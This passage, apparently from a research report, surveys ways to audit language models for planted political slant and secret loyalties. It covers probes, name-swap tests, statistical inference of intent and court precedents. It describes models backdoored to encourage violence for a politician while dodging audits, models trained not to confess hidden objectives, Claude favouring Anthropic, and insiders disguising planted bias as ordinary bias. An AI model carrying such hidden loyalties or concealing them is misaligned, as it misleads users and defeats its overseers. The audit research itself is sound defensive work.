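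Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that both stages contribute. OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as its later versions on the eight issues, though more weakly, and the later stages used less data, but it was more lopsided. An earlier study of OLMo's views on US Supreme Court cases, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), found no significant link between those views and the data from later training. That result is weak evidence, because one of the study's two later datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10.

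### Inside Llama, before and after

These studies all look at what models write, while *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looks at what happens inside a model. It compares the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

Llama 3.1 8B processes text through 32 layers, and its internal state at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam started from earlier work that fed the chat version 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and recorded these states. A simple statistical model, called a probe, then learned to predict each author's party from those states. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 ranked the Republican's tweet as more Republican about 93.5 per cent of the time.

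The probe works by giving each of the 4,096 numbers a weight. Together the weights define a direction, ω, and the partisan score of any internal state h is

s = h · ω

that is, each number times its weight, all added up. Positive scores are on the Republican side and negative ones on the Democratic side.

#### The 84 prompts

Tam gave the base and chat versions of the model the openings of 84 sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The Vietnam War was...". Some had nothing to do with politics, including one about cooking a steak. The base model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.235, compared with 0.07 for the chat version.

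The writing also changed between the base model and the chat version. When the sentence began with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the foundation's voice. It wrote as "we" when the subject was the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The chat version described each organisation from the outside and listed what it does. Tam reports that the chat version produced balanced text on every political prompt. On the non-political subject of steak, the two versions gave similar advice.

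To investigate what produced the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each internal state down into a few recurring patterns, called features. It had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. She read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five with recognisable political content, including attacks on Biden and advocacy for progressive laws. In the base model, these features activated occasionally, sometimes on unexpected prompts. One for social justice, for example, responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. In the chat version, none of the five activated on any of the 84 prompts.

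#### Hidden or removed?

Tam then added individual features to each version's internal state as it wrote. When Tam added the anti-Biden feature at high strength, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". At the same strength, the chat version explained what the programmes were designed to do.

In her interpretation, feedback training hides partisan structure without removing it. The chat version still has internal states that separate Republicans from Democrats, but training has kept them from affecting its writing under normal conditions. She calls this neutrality a mask and warns that merely inferring a user's politics might be enough to make the model write in a partisan way.

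The best support for this comes from a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which reports that pushing the chat version along the whole partisan direction reliably reverses its stances. That would not happen if training had erased the structure. But the same result makes it hard to accept Tam's stronger claim that training "severs" the connection between the structure and the text. Her single political features moved the partisan score by at most 1.46, while the whole direction at the same setting moved it by 12, so the chat version may just need a harder push. The identical shifts she notes in both versions' scores are not evidence of shared structure, because adding a fixed list of numbers to h changes h · ω by the same amount in any model.

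She also found that looking inside a model can give a false sign of planted slant. The chat version's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, even though its text was balanced. About two-thirds of this came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Nearly a fifth came from a feature for numbered points and formal citations, a style more common among Republicans in the tweets. An auditor who trusted the score could have mistaken a habit of writing lists for a Republican slant.

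#### How far the result reaches

The study covers one small model that was already two years old. Tam expects that other training methods might work differently. Outsiders can't repeat her analysis on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their weights are private.

A more serious limit is that the probe came from the chat version. In the base model, the same direction may partly measure something other than party, and Tam accepts that the scores there may not reflect partisanship. The fall from 0.235 to 0.07 therefore shows that the two versions differ along this direction, but it is weaker evidence that training compressed partisanship in particular. A separate probe for the base model would help to settle this.

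The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of feedback. Between the two versions, Meta trained Llama on example answers, selected the best of several attempts, and used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Any of these steps could have taught the model to list perspectives instead of taking a side.

### What forced choice adds

Tam also uses her results to question the evidence for a left lean. When a forced-choice test stops a model from giving both sides, its answers may happen to match what the test counts as progressive, and the researcher then reports that the model is left-wing. For example, *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2026) made eight models agree or disagree with the Political Compass statements. All eight were rated left-leaning and libertarian. Llama 3.3, a larger relative of Tam's model, scored −0.917 on an economic scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

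*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) provides independent evidence that later training encourages neutral answers. It tested models' political stances in a format that allowed them to stay neutral. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 per cent in Gemma's base model to 22.1 per cent in its chat version, and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent in Qwen's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam studied, it rose from zero to 11.4 per cent, so nearly nine in ten answers were still not neutral after this training.

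So forced choice probably exaggerates the lean a user would notice in an essay or explanation, but it does not create all of it. The Polarization Research Lab's readers saw a left slant in answers that models had been free to balance. A model with no preference would also be unlikely to keep picking the same side when forced to choose. A preference revealed by forced choice could still determine which option the model puts first in the housing memo, even if the wording is balanced. An auditor should test both forced-choice and open-ended answers, since a model can be balanced in one and slanted in the other.

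### From the stage to the cause

Suppose an auditor finds that the ministry's model began to favour construction only after it was trained on ranked answers. This makes it less likely that someone seeded the web with articles about housing, and gives the auditor reason to examine the people who handled the ratings. But the lean could come from raters who simply liked construction, from an insider who altered the rankings or, as *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests, from raters guessing what their employer wanted. Knowing the training stage therefore narrows the possible causes but does not establish a motive.

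The training stage at which a slant appears can mislead an auditor about its source. Aldahoul and colleagues found that chat versions took much more consistent positions than their base models. A slant from the original training text might therefore be too erratic to measure in the base model and become visible only after later training, leading the auditor to suspect the wrong team. Tam's work raises the opposite possibility, that later training could hide a slant in ordinary conversation but leave it accessible to anyone who knows how to bring it out.

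Access to a model's training data and the versions saved during training can help a lot in separating the causes of a bias. OLMo 3's developers released both, and *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to trace a bias towards harmless options. In the chat version, the bias stayed flat until the model learned from ranked answers, then jumped. The reasoning version went through the same stages but never developed the bias, because its rankings compared solutions from a strong model and a weak one, while the chat version's compared conversational replies. The training stage alone therefore doesn't explain the bias, which appeared with only one kind of data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also used OLMo 3's saved versions, and found that the total bias it measured roughly doubled when the model learned from example answers and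 kept growing afterwards.

Neither study was about party politics, but the method would work for the ministry's model. If the base model already favours construction about as strongly as its training text does, little of the preference came from the feedback team. If the preference first appears after training on the rankings, the developer can repeat that stage, leaving out a different supplier's batch each time. A view that most raters share should remain whichever batch is left out. If the preference disappears when one batch is removed, it came from that batch, and the auditor knows whose work to examine, though the supplier may have ranked the answers in good faith.

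## Whether favour towards one faction stands out from ideology

Outsiders who can't see a company's training records can judge a model only by its answers. A model that generally favours housing construction can look just like one that serves the pro-building faction. But Kwon points out that a loyal model should give its principal special treatment, so an auditor can list the plausible principals and test for each.

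In a matched-pair test, an auditor asks a model to assess a housing bill from one minister, then repeats the request with other ministers' names. A model biased only towards construction should rate the bill highly whoever proposes it, while one that favours a particular minister should rate her version higher, by more than its ratings normally vary between names.

### Testing 200 principals

Testing many possible principals produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 principals and flags any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, the auditor should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms even if the model favours none of them.

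If the model is loyal to one person on the list and the test has an 80 per cent chance of catching this, the auditor should expect about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. A name picked at random from those flagged has about a 7 per cent chance of being the real principal.

The auditor could use a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/200, or 0.025 per cent, but would then need about 2.6 times as many answers for every name to keep the same chance of catching the loyalty. Retesting only the 11 flagged names with new prompts needs fewer answers and leaves an average of 0.5 false alarms, although the chance of catching the real principal in both rounds falls to 64 per cent.

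But retesting removes only the alarms caused by chance. If a model favours a minister because its training text praises her, it will favour her in every round. With enough answers, the auditor would find a real difference in how the model treats almost any two people on the list. It is therefore more useful to compare the favour shown to one person with how much the model's treatment of similar people ordinarily varies. This variation resembles the noise floor between models, but it is easier to measure, because one model provides 199 comparisons and there are only a dozen or so major models.

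### An audit of models loyal to a politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried to detect loyalties they had planted. They built versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), each secretly loyal to the same politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

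Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations written to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians. Swapping names therefore separates the principal from other politicians almost perfectly, provided the auditor knows what kind of conversation triggers the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level, they used five methods with fixed prompts, such as asking the model about its loyalty, writing the start of a confession for it to finish, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the methods and models.

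| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the circumstances that set off the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal's name | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the circumstances and the name | 0–33% |

The name alone gave the auditor some chance, but knowing the circumstances without the name didn't help. This supports Kwon's idea of starting from a list of principals. Even with the right name, though, the best result at level 4 was 5 revealing answers out of 30.

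The zeros partly reflect a strict standard. An answer counted only if it named the politician, identified extreme supporters as the trigger and involved encouraging them to do harm. A model that merely praised the politician more than his rivals would have passed. One advantage of this standard was that the fixed prompts produced no false detections in the three original Qwen models at any level.

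#### Loyal-looking answers from an ordinary model

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. They ran 20 audits per model at each level. Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the original ones until level 5, where it played angry supporters of the politician who were ready to take extreme action. At that level, human readers saw loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of the audits of the three loyal models.

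However, they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of the audits of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which nobody had made loyal to anyone, and in only 40 per cent of the audits of its loyal counterpart. An auditor who relied on these rates would have accused the wrong model. The original model probably sounded loyal because small models often go along with whatever an insistent user wants, so when the user is a fanatical supporter of a politician, the model sounds like one too. The rates are rough because there were only 20 audits per model.

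Swapping the politician's name should help here, because a model that goes along with everyone would go along with any politician's supporters. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The fixed prompts produced detections in 9 of 50 answers (18 per cent) for the real principal and 2 to 4 of 50 (4 to 8 per cent) for the others, but the confidence intervals overlap. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the real principal from the others.

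When Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, with the name but without the circumstances, they found no meaningful difference between the politicians. Swapping the politicians could therefore confirm a loyalty the auditor already understood in detail, but not discover one. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal in every plausible set of circumstances, but warn that this quickly becomes too expensive. With 200 principals, 10 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 40,000 conversations. A government could probably afford that, but the money would be wasted if the right circumstances were not among the ten.

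#### Loyalty to a type of politician

Another version of the 7-billion-parameter model was less selective. An AI judge flagged it for encouraging extreme action on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, though the judge tended to flag too many and the true count may be 13. The model did this more often for politicians who resembled the principal. For one of them, it did so in 9 of 17 conversations, and for another, in none of 11. The samples are small, but Lamerton and Roger conclude that this model had learned loyalty to a category of politician.

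An auditor of such a model needs to compare its treatment of the principal with its treatment of both his closest allies and his opponents. Comparing him only with his allies might make his treatment look normal, while comparing him only with opponents would make the difference look like ideology. Even with both comparisons, the result may fall between personal loyalty and a political preference.

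#### What carries over to a mild slant

The planted behaviour was extreme and narrow, so these detection rates are not estimates for a model that puts construction first a little too often. A mild slant affects ordinary requests, so an auditor can find it more easily, without guessing what triggers it. But it is harder to recognise as a problem, because a memo that puts construction first looks normal, while a model encouraging sabotage is obviously wrong.

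The same difference affects searches of the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were planted, compared with 1 of 3 when one in 32 was planted. The conference abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that defenders will probably need to monitor training data and examine models internally as well as question them. But a monitor that flags calls for violence might not flag any of a thousand reasonable conversations about building permits.

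### Audits with more tools

Other audits have had more success. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking: the model pursued high scores from its training system at the expense of what its developers wanted. According to Lamerton and Roger, the auditors had varying levels of access. Sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool Tam used on Llama, could recover the objective, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

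Three out of four is encouraging, but a single objective can't show how often auditors would succeed with others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

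With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best additional tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of unfinished texts, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best questioning tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

One of the 14 behaviours, criticising AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation, is close to a planted slant on a single policy. For one model with this behaviour, the investigator found the slant in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by picking up patterns related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about the subject. Two of the questioning tools raised it to 15. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right subject, and the slant was fairly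 easy to see after that.

Another behaviour was to favour one group of users, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool had the models write the user's messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated users from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts on one model and 15 of 16 on another. This suggests that Kwon's list could be shortened in practice by using a broad search to find candidate principals and matched pairs to test them.

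The scoring was generous for this purpose, since an auditor who accuses ten ministers and is right about one has not helped much. Sheshadri and colleagues also left in place any quirks their starting model already had, and acknowledge that an investigator could report a real problem they had not planted. They could check each guess against a list of what they had planted, which an auditor of a commercial model would not have.

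### Favour that nobody is known to have planted

Models' favouritism towards their own developers suggests what an auditor might find in a model that nobody is known to have tampered with. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, a user with an interesting job at one AI company has a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asks only for research papers on whether interesting work matters, with short summaries. The researchers swapped the names of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between the two jobs and had another model judge whether each summary supported staying or leaving.

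All the Claude models tested presented the research as more favourable to leaving a job when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 per cent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, compared with 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. As with the rent memo, a reader who checked every paper and summary might find nothing wrong.

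The researchers think this favouritism is unlikely to be intended. Anthropic trains Claude on a published constitution, which says the company does not want Claude to privilege its interests when helping users. But the same document describes Anthropic's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success, and the researchers suggest that these passages could have led to the bias despite that instruction.

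The comparison between companies warrants caution. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models and kept those that produced a bias, so the results may exaggerate Claude's bias relative to other models'. Most of the effects are also small. But even a small, accidental preference is a problem for an auditor looking for secret loyalties, because it would show up again in every retest.

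An auditor also cannot treat a model's silence about a preference as a sign of tampering, because models can leave ordinary preferences undisclosed just as they would planted ones. In the job experiment, most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1 per cent of their answers. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which did so in 54.6 per cent of answers when Anthropic made the offer and 6.1 per cent when Anthropic was the current employer. Grok's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views raises the same difficulty, because it favoured a particular person but did not establish that anyone had planned it.

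### When politicians' records differ

Name swaps work best when the name should make no difference to the answer, but a politician's name often should make a difference. If one minister has a fraud conviction and another does not, a model would be wrong to rate them equally trustworthy with a budget. An auditor who swaps two politicians' names and gets different answers has to work out how much of the difference the politicians' records justify.

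Two other experiments in *Value Leakage* show that the wording of the question can reduce this problem. In one, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The researchers meant the company's name to be irrelevant, but some models interpreted the question as partly about that company's prospects. Gemini, for example, sometimes discussed Google's computing power and the threat to its advertising business, which largely explains its apparent bias against Google.

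The other is the experiment with tagged posts, in which the user asks whether any company will achieve artificial general intelligence. The tagged company's prospects are not a good reason to change the answer, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic. This is better evidence of favouritism than the investment question.

An auditor of the ministry's model could do something similar by asking it to summarise a report on rents and varying which minister the covering letter names. The ministers' records have no bearing on what the report says. The drawback is that a loyal model may not favour its principal in a summary, where doing so may serve no purpose. Loyalty would matter most in requests such as whether to approve the minister's plan, but her record is often relevant to those too.

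A label alone can affect which answer an AI agent prefers. *Value Leakage* describes an experiment in which agents picked the best answer to each question from a file. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. On mathematical questions, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, chose the answer attributed to an older Claude model 37 per cent of the time and the one attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o 26 per cent of the time. An unbiased agent would have chosen each 25 per cent of the time.

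The agent may have favoured the older Claude model only because it thought that model was better at mathematics. Agents did generally prefer the labels of more capable models. To test this explanation, the researchers asked the models to rate each other's abilities, but the ratings did not match the preferences between the two companies. A similar check would be harder with politicians, because there is no agreed measure of how good a minister is.

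The most practical approach is to compare each politician with several others of similar rank, prominence and record. This doesn't work for a prime minister, who has no close matches, but a junior minister may have a dozen. The auditor could instead invent politicians with identical records, but favour towards a real person might not extend to an invented one. The auditor could also give real politicians invented records, but the model may detect that they are false and that it is being tested.

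### Separating a faction from its ideas

An auditor can distinguish loyalty to a faction from agreement with it by attributing each policy to each side. The table shows how often two imaginary models might approve a proposal. One favours housing construction, and the other is loyal to the building wing.

| Proposal | Believes in construction | Loyal to the building wing |
|---|---|---|
| Building wing proposes more construction | 60% | 60% |
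| Rent-control wing proposes rent controls | 40% | 40% |
| Building wing proposes rent controls | 40% | 60% |
| Rent-control wing proposes more construction | 60% | 40% |

The first two rows describe normal politics, and the models behave identically there, so an auditor who tested only realistic proposals could not tell them apart, however many questions they asked. The last two rows separate the models completely, but a model may recognise these proposals as artificial. A real model could also have some of both preferences, or treat a wing's support as a sign that a policy is practical, much as voters trust a party they usually agree with.

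An alternative is to look for issues on which the faction disagrees with people who otherwise share its ideology. There may be few of these. Suppose the building wing differs from its ideological neighbours on 4 of 40 issues, and someone shifts a model 20 points towards the wing on each of the four. The model's overall average moves by only

(4 × 20 + 36 × 0)/40 = 2 points,

a shift that is nearly invisible against ordinary differences between models. The auditor therefore has to test the four issues separately.

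To see how much this helps, suppose that each untampered model has a general lean that affects all 40 issues equally, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models, and that its position on each issue varies independently by a further 15 points. In this invented example, the auditor can ask unlimited questions and accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| What the auditor measures | Shift caused by tampering | Standard deviation among untampered models | Chance of detection |
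|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 40 issues | 2 points | 5.5 points | 7% |
| Average of the 4 issues | 20 points | 9.0 points | 60% |
| Average of the 4 minus average of the other 36 | 20 points | 7.9 points | 72% |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring the four issues separately instead of averaging them with the 36 that the tampering did not affect. Subtracting the other 36 helps a little more because it removes the model's general lean, which ideology explains. Detection would be less likely if the variation were larger than 15 points, and some real issues probably do vary more than that.

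The auditor also has to choose the four issues before seeing the results. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 issues from 40, and some of those sets will look suspicious in any model. Under the same assumptions, the four issues on which an untampered model most favoured the building wing would be about 25 points above its average, a bigger gap than the tampering produced. The auditor could avoid this problem by taking the list from votes in which the two wings split. If the model then favoured the building wing on those four issues and nowhere else, general ideology would be a poor explanation. However, a few prolific columnists from that wing could have produced the same pattern through the training text.

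## Whether output statistics can show intent

An auditor who sees only a model's answers has to infer intent from a pattern in those answers before accusing anyone of planting a slant. There is a simple argument that nobody can do this.

### Two histories with the same answers

Intent is a fact about how people made a model, and testing its answers shows only what it does now. Suppose an employee at one company secretly adjusts the training to help the building wing, while at another company nobody intends any slant but the raters happen to like construction. If the two models are equally likely to give any particular answer to any prompt, then any test result is equally likely from either, and testing can't help an auditor tell which company made a given model, however many questions they ask.

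The argument is valid, and in some cases it applies to more than the models' answers. Suppose managers at two otherwise identical companies each tell raters to be sceptical of rent controls, one because she trusts the economists and the other as a hidden favour to the minister. Examining the models' internals or reading the training data wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, and only evidence about the managers would.

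But the argument applies only if the answers match for every input, which seldom happens in practice because people with different motives tend to do different things. The first manager would probably revise her line if new research contradicted it, and the second if the minister changed her mind. An insider who fears discovery may train the model to behave differently under evaluation, which an honest rater has no reason to do. None of these differences is certain, so answers can't prove intent, but they can still be evidence if they are more common under one explanation than the other.

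### How much a pattern counts

The strength of evidence from output statistics depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 models have a planted slant, which gives 100 planted cases and 9,900 ordinary ones.

Suppose the auditor finds a general lean towards construction, which appears in 60 per cent of planted cases and 40 per cent of ordinary ones. Among 100 planted cases and 9,900 ordinary ones, 60 planted and 3,960 ordinary cases would show this lean. The chance that a model with the lean is a planted case is therefore 60 out of 4,020, or about 1.5 per cent, up from 1 per cent before the finding.

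Now say the auditor finds something more distinctive, such as a model that favours the building wing only where the two wings disagree and switches sides when the wing does. Suppose this appears in 60 per cent of planted cases but only 1 per cent of ordinary ones. That makes 60 planted cases and 99 ordinary ones, so the chance is 60 out of 159, or about 38 per cent. The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

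Here the odds before the test are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 60/1 = 60, so the odds after the test are about 0.61 to 1, which is again a probability of 38 per cent.

An auditor who accused every company with such a model would still be wrong more often than right. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 per cent. The same pattern would raise a starting figure of 0.1 per cent to about 6 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to 87 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, which should be higher for a company with a hidden stake in the housing bill than for one with no interest in the subject.

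Failing to find the distinctive pattern is only mildly reassuring. It lowers the probability that the slant was planted from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, because 40 per cent of planted cases don't show the pattern.

#### The rate among ordinary models

The likelihood ratio of 60 depends on the claim that only 1 per cent of ordinary models show the pattern, which is very hard to establish. The auditor would need to test many models that nobody has tampered with, but there are only a dozen or so major models. If the auditor tests 12 and none shows the pattern, the true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, since a pattern that common would be absent from all 12 about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the auditor would need to test 299 untampered models and find the pattern in none of them.

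| Share of planted cases with the pattern | Share of ordinary models with it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of planting, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 60% | 22% | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 11% |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 38% |

Those 12 models learned from much of the same text, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent models would. Some of them could also contain planted slants that nobody has found, in which case the auditor would overestimate how often the pattern arises by accident. Researchers could get a better estimate by training hundreds of small models on varied text and ratings, though small models may not pick up the same habits as a commercial one.

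#### Imitating ordinary bias

An insider who expects an audit can choose a slant that ordinary models already have, aiming for the result that the identical-answers argument describes. Suppose nine out of ten insiders do this well enough that their models show the distinctive pattern no more often than ordinary models do. The pattern then appears in 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 per cent of planted cases. The likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 6.9, and the probability after a positive test falls from 38 per cent to about 6.5. If every insider did it, the ratio would be one and the test could not distinguish planted slant from ordinary bias.

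An insider who wants the model to serve the wing through every change of policy has to accept a pattern more distinctive than ordinary political bias. An insider who only wants the model to promote the wing's usual ideas gives up nothing by imitating ordinary bias, and is the hardest to catch.

### What courts have inferred from numbers

US courts have long had to decide when statistics can show intent, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids deliberate discrimination but not every unequal result. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted statistics as grounds for presuming intent. Rodrigo Partida, convicted of burglary in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county discriminated against Mexican-Americans when it chose grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring charges. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the county's population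 but 39 per cent of the people summoned over 11 years (339 of 870).

The Court compared this with a random draw:

1. The expected number of Mexican-Americans is 870 × 0.791, or about 688.
2. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12.
3. The shortfall is 688 − 339 = 349, which is about 29 standard deviations.

The gap was 29 standard deviations, and the chance of one so large in a random draw was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. This rules out only chance as an explanation. If a model puts construction first in 55 per cent of its rent memos, an auditor who collects about 84,000 of them will also find a gap of 29 standard deviations, but still won't know why the model does it.

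Besides the improbability, the five justices in the majority considered that a few commissioners had picked the names largely at their own discretion and that Spanish surnames were easy to recognise. They therefore presumed discrimination and required Texas to explain the gap. Texas offered almost no explanation, and it called the judge who had appointed the commissioners but not the commissioners. The majority stressed that a state might be able to explain such a gap in another case. A lower court had suggested that the commissioners came from the richer classes and tended to choose people like themselves, which resembles ordinary bias. The Supreme Court did not decide how the law would treat a purely economic bias.

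Ten years later, in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to infer intent from a much more elaborate study. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was on death row in Georgia for murdering a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. Defendants charged with killing white people were sentenced to death in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for those charged with killing Black people. After Baldus accounted for 39 non-racial variables, the first group was still 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death.

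The majority assumed that the study was statistically valid, but held that it could not show a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case. The Texas figures reflected the choices of a small body applying a short list of legal qualifications, while the Georgia figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries with different members, each free to consider almost anything about the defendant and the crime. Texas could have called its commissioners to testify, but courts may not question jurors about their motives, and the majority thought it wrong to make prosecutors defend decisions from years before. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the majority demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

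The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* describes a 2019 study by Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau, who followed Baldus's cases to the end of the legal process and concluded that he had understated the disparity. But a larger disparity would not have answered the majority's main objection, which was about how far anyone could trace a statewide pattern to the people who decided one case.

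#### Which case a language model resembles

In some ways, a slanted model is closer to the Texas case. One company controls the training and can produce witnesses and records. The McCleskey majority accepted that an employer's decisions over time are fairly attributable to the employer, so an unexplained gap can indicate a consistent policy. An auditor can also ask a model the same question twice, changing only the minister's name. The two answers are far more comparable than any two murder cases.

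But the Texas court could compare the jury lists with a census, and no census shows what share of memos should begin with construction. Someone in Hidalgo County also chose every name on the lists, whereas nobody chooses a model's answers one by one. The model's lean may come from thousands of raters and millions of web pages, which makes it more like the combined verdicts of Georgia's juries. An honest company may be unable to explain why its model leans, so its failure to explain the lean is weaker evidence of intent than the Texas commissioners' silence. Even a justified presumption against the company would not identify the employee responsible.

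The most useful idea to borrow is the shift in the burden of proof. Even if a striking pattern is too weak to prove intent alone, it can oblige whoever holds the records to produce them. The majority in Castaneda added that a commissioner's simple denial would not have been enough, and a regulator could apply the same standard to a company.

In rare cases, the Court has treated a pattern as nearly conclusive evidence of intent because it was so strange. The McCleskey opinion gives the example of *Gomillion v. Lightfoot*, in which a state legislature changed a city's boundary from a square to a 28-sided figure, excluding 395 of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters. Innocent explanations would almost never produce that shape, so the likelihood ratio is very large. A model that reversed its housing advice every time the building wing did, without any access to news of the change,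 would be about as hard to explain innocently.

### What studies of news slant add

Researchers who study the news face a similar problem, because a newspaper may slant its coverage to suit its readers or its owner. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the slant of American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of members of Congress. For example, "death tax" counted as Republican language and "estate tax" as Democratic. They also estimated what slant would earn each newspaper the most money, given the politics of its local readers. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20 per cent of the variation in slant, and who owned the newspaper explained far less.

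An auditor could do something similar by predicting a model's lean from its training text, its raters' opinions and its customers' tastes, then examining what the prediction doesn't explain. But newspapers serve many local markets with different politics, while a company usually offers the same model to everyone, so the auditor would have little variation to learn from. The unexplained part would also not necessarily be deliberate. In the newspaper study, readers' preferences left most of the variation unexplained, and ownership explained little of what remained.

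Demand is also a less innocent explanation for slant when governments buy the model. A newspaper that leans right to please its readers is trying to sell copies. But if an AI company slants its model towards construction to please its largest customer, a housing ministry controlled by the building wing, it favours a faction by satisfying demand.

Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, separated the causes in another way, by studying local television stations before and after Sinclair Broadcast Group bought them. They compared the change in those stations' news with the change in other programmes in the same markets. After the purchase, the stations covered more national politics, moved to the right and lost a small share of their viewers. The other programmes faced the same local events and audiences, so the comparison is good evidence that the new owner caused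 the shift. The loss of viewers also makes it hard to argue that Sinclair was just giving people what they wanted.

This is still stronger evidence of cause than of intent. An owner might move coverage to the right for political reasons, or because sharing nationally produced segments among many stations saves money and those segments happen to lean right.

The same design could work for models. An auditor could look for a shift in a model's output after its company changes hands, appoints a new head of its feedback team or wins a government contract, and compare it with other companies' models over the same weeks. This would control for news events that affect every model with web search. The design would work less well than it did for television, because a change of control at an AI company is a single case and may coincide with a new model trained on new data.

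### Evidence outside the answers

#### Timing

To use dates as evidence, an auditor needs to know when a model changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect changes from the model's answers alone. The auditor asks the same open-ended questions on two dates and collects several answers to each. A second model converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates. If hardly any of the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

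Kröger and Barkett tested this by altering system prompts. In one experiment, the altered prompts assigned models a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told them to let it guide their answers without mentioning it. Although the questions were about politics in general rather than the conspiracy, the method distinguished altered from unaltered prompts with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. In a similar experiment with religious beliefs, accuracy was 95 to 98 per cent.

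The method detects a change but not whether it was political. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. They did not test changes made through training. If an auditor ran it every day at their 5 per cent threshold, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changed.

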